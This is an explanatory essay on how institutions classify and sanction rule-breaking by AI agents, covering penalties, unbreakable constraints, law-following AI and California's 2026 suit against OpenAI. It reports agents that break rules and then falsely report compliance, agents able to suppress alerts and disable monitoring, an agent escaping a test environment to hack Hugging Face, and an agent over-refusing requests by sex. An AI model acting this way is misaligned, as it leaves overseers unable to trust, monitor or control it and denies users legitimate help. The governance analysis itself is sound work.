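
| Kind | Example | How the agent behaves | What the institution does |
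|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner. | It hides the violation and hopes to avoid the fine. | It applies the sanction and checks whether its monitoring needs to improve. |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. | It gives a justification and is indifferent to who sees. | It records the violation but waives or reduces the sanction. |
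| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding. | They act openly, explain why the rule should change and accept the ban. | It applies the sanction and records the protest for a review of the rule. |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines. | It acts openly, gives no reason and welcomes the sanction. | It applies the sanction, ignores the case when reviewing the rule, and may review the sanction. |

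Unintentional violations usually get a milder response than deliberate ones, and they can show that the institution needs to explain its rules better.

The institution handles each event in a fixed order:

1. It opens a case record, even if the agent may have complied.
2. It works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any of them.
3. If information is missing or inconsistent, it amends the record and notes why.
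4. It checks any justification against the evidence, and waives the sanction if its policy allows.
5. It classifies the remaining violations. Any that fit no other category count as direct violations.
6. It responds, and if new evidence later changes the classification, it records the change.

A waiver leaves the norm unchanged. The taxi with the sick passenger still broke the speed limit, so anyone reading the records can see how often such exceptions occur.

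The paper also models how an agent decides whether to disobey. Each reason has one weight for how strongly it supports an option and another for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if its support at least equals the weight against it, and required if the alternative is unacceptable. In the activists' choice between open protest and obedience, protest has 8 points of support and 3 against it, while obedience has 4 points of support and 5 against it, so protest is required. But Slavkovik and colleagues chose these weights by hand, and the result is sensitive to small changes. If avoiding a ban gave obedience one more point of support, both options would be acceptable.

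Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the system on real cases. They assume the institution never makes mistakes, and they leave appeals and whistleblowing to future work.

### Applying the four kinds to AI agents

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that replacing norms with constraints in digital environments can violate people's basic rights, for instance by making civil disobedience impossible. A hospital robot has no comparable right to take Route A, but the warning still matters when software acts for a person. A posting tool that refuses to upload an activist's image also blocks the activist's protest.

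The classification depends partly on whether the agent accepts the sanction, but often somebody else bears it. The owner of the speeding car pays its fines. In another of the paper's examples, a household robot ignores a request for a beer and goes to recharge, and the sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer. The institution therefore has to examine the owner's or manufacturer's motives as well as the machine's behaviour.

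The agent's stated reasons are also weak evidence. The tests by Lee and colleagues showed that language-model agents sometimes break a rule and then report that they complied. Slavkovik and colleagues accept a justification if it is relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence, but a language model can easily invent one that meets these conditions. An institution should therefore ask for positive evidence from an independent source when it assesses an AI agent's justification, such as a record of the passenger's emergency call.

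The scheme doesn't handle risk-taking well. A robot that takes Route B isn't trying to enter the ward, but its model gives a 5% chance that it will. Calling a violation unintentional seems too lenient when 1,000 trips at that risk will produce about 50 violations. For laws that depend on intent, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. That test suits the robot better, especially if the investigator applies it to all 1,000 trips together.

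Civil disobedience applies least well to AI agents. A platform learns that 1,000 people care about a rule when 1,000 activists accept a ban for breaking it, but the same violation by 1,000 copies of one model may show only how one company trained that model.

The case for exceptions carries over best, but allowing exceptions doesn't require letting the agent break the rule whenever it sees fit. The hospital could add an emergency release that opens the ward door, sounds an alarm and records the robot's reason. The patient would get the blood, and staff could check afterwards whether the emergency was real.

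### Sorting the rules

When deciding which rules to make unbreakable, it helps to ask whether anyone can undo the harm from breaking a rule and whether an exception can wait for a person to approve it.

| Rule | Can somebody undo the harm? | Can an exception wait? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter the ward without permission | Not always | Usually | A lock with an emergency release |
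| Refund only verified customers | Yes, if the shop holds the payment | Yes | Block the refund, but let staff override the block |
| Do not switch off the monitoring system | Often not, because the missing records are lost | Yes | Block it, with no override for the agent |
| Do not cross a solid line | Not if it causes a crash | No | A penalty, with exceptions for emergencies |

An unbreakable rule also needs a program that can recognise violations reliably and a safe way for the agent to stop. If either is missing, the designer may have to rely on a penalty.

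### Prices and sanctions

Economists distinguish penalties that act as prices from those that act as sanctions, a distinction the legal economist Robert Cooter explores in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what you pay to do something permitted, such as parking at a meter, and a sanction is what you suffer for doing something forbidden, such as parking in front of a fire station. Living Economics' short summary, *Prices and Sanctions?*, points out that a sanction makes costs jump at the edge of the forbidden zone, while a price does not.

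Sanctions are easier to set when the penalty jumps at a limit. Suppose a hospital robot earns 12v − 3v² points for driving at v metres per second. It drives at 2 without a sanction, but the hospital wants it to drive at 1. A charge of 6 points per metre per second achieves this, but a charge of 5 would make it drive at 1.17, and a charge of 7 at 0.83. The hospital could instead set a limit of 1 and fine the robot for exceeding it. The robot gains at most 3 points by speeding, so any fine above 3 keeps it at exactly 1. The hospital still has to choose the right limit, but the fine only has to be large enough.

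Putting a price on breaking a rule, in the form of a penalty, works better than making the rule unbreakable when the hospital wants robots to break it in some cases but not others. A robot carrying urgent blood would accept the penalty to go faster, and one carrying laundry would not. Living Economics describes pricing as particularly efficient when the costs of complying, and the benefits of not complying, differ widely.

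An agent that maximises expected value, however, will break a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. If an urgent delivery doubles the value of speed, the robot gains 6 points by speeding, and a fine of 4 no longer stops it. Many people would still keep to the limit. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, writes that nobody believes penalties explain all compliance, and that it is questionable whether they are even the typical reason for it. The robot has only its reward function, without the habits, conscience or reputation that also restrain people. A fine that works well on human drivers may therefore fail to deter a robot.

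### Where a very large penalty falls short

Setting the penalty high enough that no gain exceeds it can work if the rewards are limited and the agent has a safe alternative. For example, a penalty above 5,000 keeps the hospital robot in its dock.

A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets, which limits how much fines can deter it. If a company has assets of $50 million and the authority detects 20% of violations, the expected fine can't exceed $10 million, so a violation worth $12 million to the company is still profitable. Insurance can weaken the incentive to comply further. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the argument that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers can price the risks accurately or reduce them. Insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have improved security practices much.

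Imposing the maximum penalty for one violation also leaves nothing to deter the next. If the hospital permanently switches off any robot that enters the ward, a robot already inside loses nothing more by hitting a bed. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre warn against excessive sanctions for this reason.

Finally, a huge penalty can rule out justified exceptions as firmly as removing the forbidden plans does, but without the same guarantee that the robot will obey the rule. The penalty would keep the robot from bringing blood to the patient, but the robot could still enter the ward because of a labelling error or incomplete training.

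### Governing the agent or the firm

Constant and colleagues distinguish agent governance, which steers a machine's behaviour, from actor governance, which steers the people and companies that build and deploy it. A lock on the ward door and a penalty in the robot's reward function are agent governance, while a fine on the robot's supplier is actor governance.

Fining the supplier and governing the agent are usually both necessary. A fine prevents violations only if it leads somebody to change the robot. Agent governance does not settle who chooses the rules, and a manufacturer can build a violation into the design. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car may roll through a stop, although traffic law generally requires a complete stop.

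"Regulation by design" means achieving a legal aim through the way a product works. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified four constraints on behaviour: markets, laws, norms and architecture. A speed bump is an example of architecture, and it slows every car, including those whose drivers would happily pay a fine. Lessig argued that architecture is especially powerful online because people design everything there, and O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. Some designs are much stronger than others. For example, blocking a tool call is a stronger constraint than training a model not to make it.

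### Law-following AI and its critics

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that, at least in high-stakes settings, the law should require AI agents to refuse to act illegally even when their users order it. They call such agents law-following AIs. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. They compare it to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who cares only about the consequences of breaking the law. An agent that weighs fines against rewards behaves like the bad man. A law-following AI would instead act as if the law were a reason in itself.

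The proposal has several parts:

- The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.
- The agents would read and interpret laws themselves, so programmers would not have to translate each one into code.
- The duties would centre on basic laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and agents might be allowed to take some legal risks.
- In the most sensitive roles, an agent would have to pass a test of its compliance before anybody could deploy it.

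O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case for requiring AI agents to obey the law strongest when those agents work for the government. Human officials can refuse an illegal order, and the fear of prosecution gives them a reason to. An AI agent does not fear prison, and legal immunities often protect the state from lawsuits.

Whether an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws depends on whose preferences it follows. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent which faithfully serves a criminal will help to commit crimes. This counts against an objection from a commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, who argued that an AI which follows human preferences would obey any such law anyway.

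A more serious, technical objection is that developers may not be able to make legal compliance last. Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises this doubt in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, despite finding a precedent in Spanish law for entities that lack legal personality. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee. A law-following AI would therefore be one that seldom breaks the law, and a regulator would have to decide what rate of violations to accept.

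Participants in the 2025 workshop worried about the opposite problem, an agent that follows the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also apply laws more strictly than legislators ever expected. Somebody would have to decide whether the agent follows the letter of a law or its purpose. An agent might also learn to refuse more requests from men because men commit more violent crime, and those refusals could themselves be illegal discrimination.

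### Who sets the limits and who may lift them

Whoever benefits from a risk should not set the limit alone. If the robot uses its full 1% cap by mixing Routes B and C, the laboratory gains 0.55 points per trip over Route C alone, and ward violations rise tenfold. The laboratory might think this worthwhile, but the patients bear the risk, so someone who represents them should help choose the cap.

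The power to waive a rule once should also be separate from the power to change it. A nurse might let the robot in for one visit, while only the hospital's safety committee could change the rule for every robot. The robot should have neither power, and it must not be able to disable the system that monitors it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An agent with that ability can evade any rule whose enforcement depends on monitoring.

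To review a violation, an investigator needs to know:

- which version of the rule was in force;
- what the sensors and labelling function reported;
- which actions were available and which one the agent took;
- who granted any permission or waiver, and on what evidence;
- what happened as a result, and who later changed the record.

The system should store these facts where the agent cannot alter them. Workshop participants also discussed recording the agent's reasoning. This record can help people assign liability and contest a decision, but it may not show the real cause of an action.

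### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit now tests who answers for an agent's violations. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Boone, the state calls the company a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

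The suit against OpenAI is actor governance because it targets the company rather than the agent. A court order to change how OpenAI builds and tests its models could lead to regulation by design. Making the company surrender its profits from detected violations would not be enough to deter it if others go undetected, because it would keep the profits from those.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents. The state also alleges in its suit that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.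 It also says that "every major AI lab" faces the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

As with Waymo's school-bus violations, even with a full list of incidents, the state could not calculate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how many of them OpenAI monitored.
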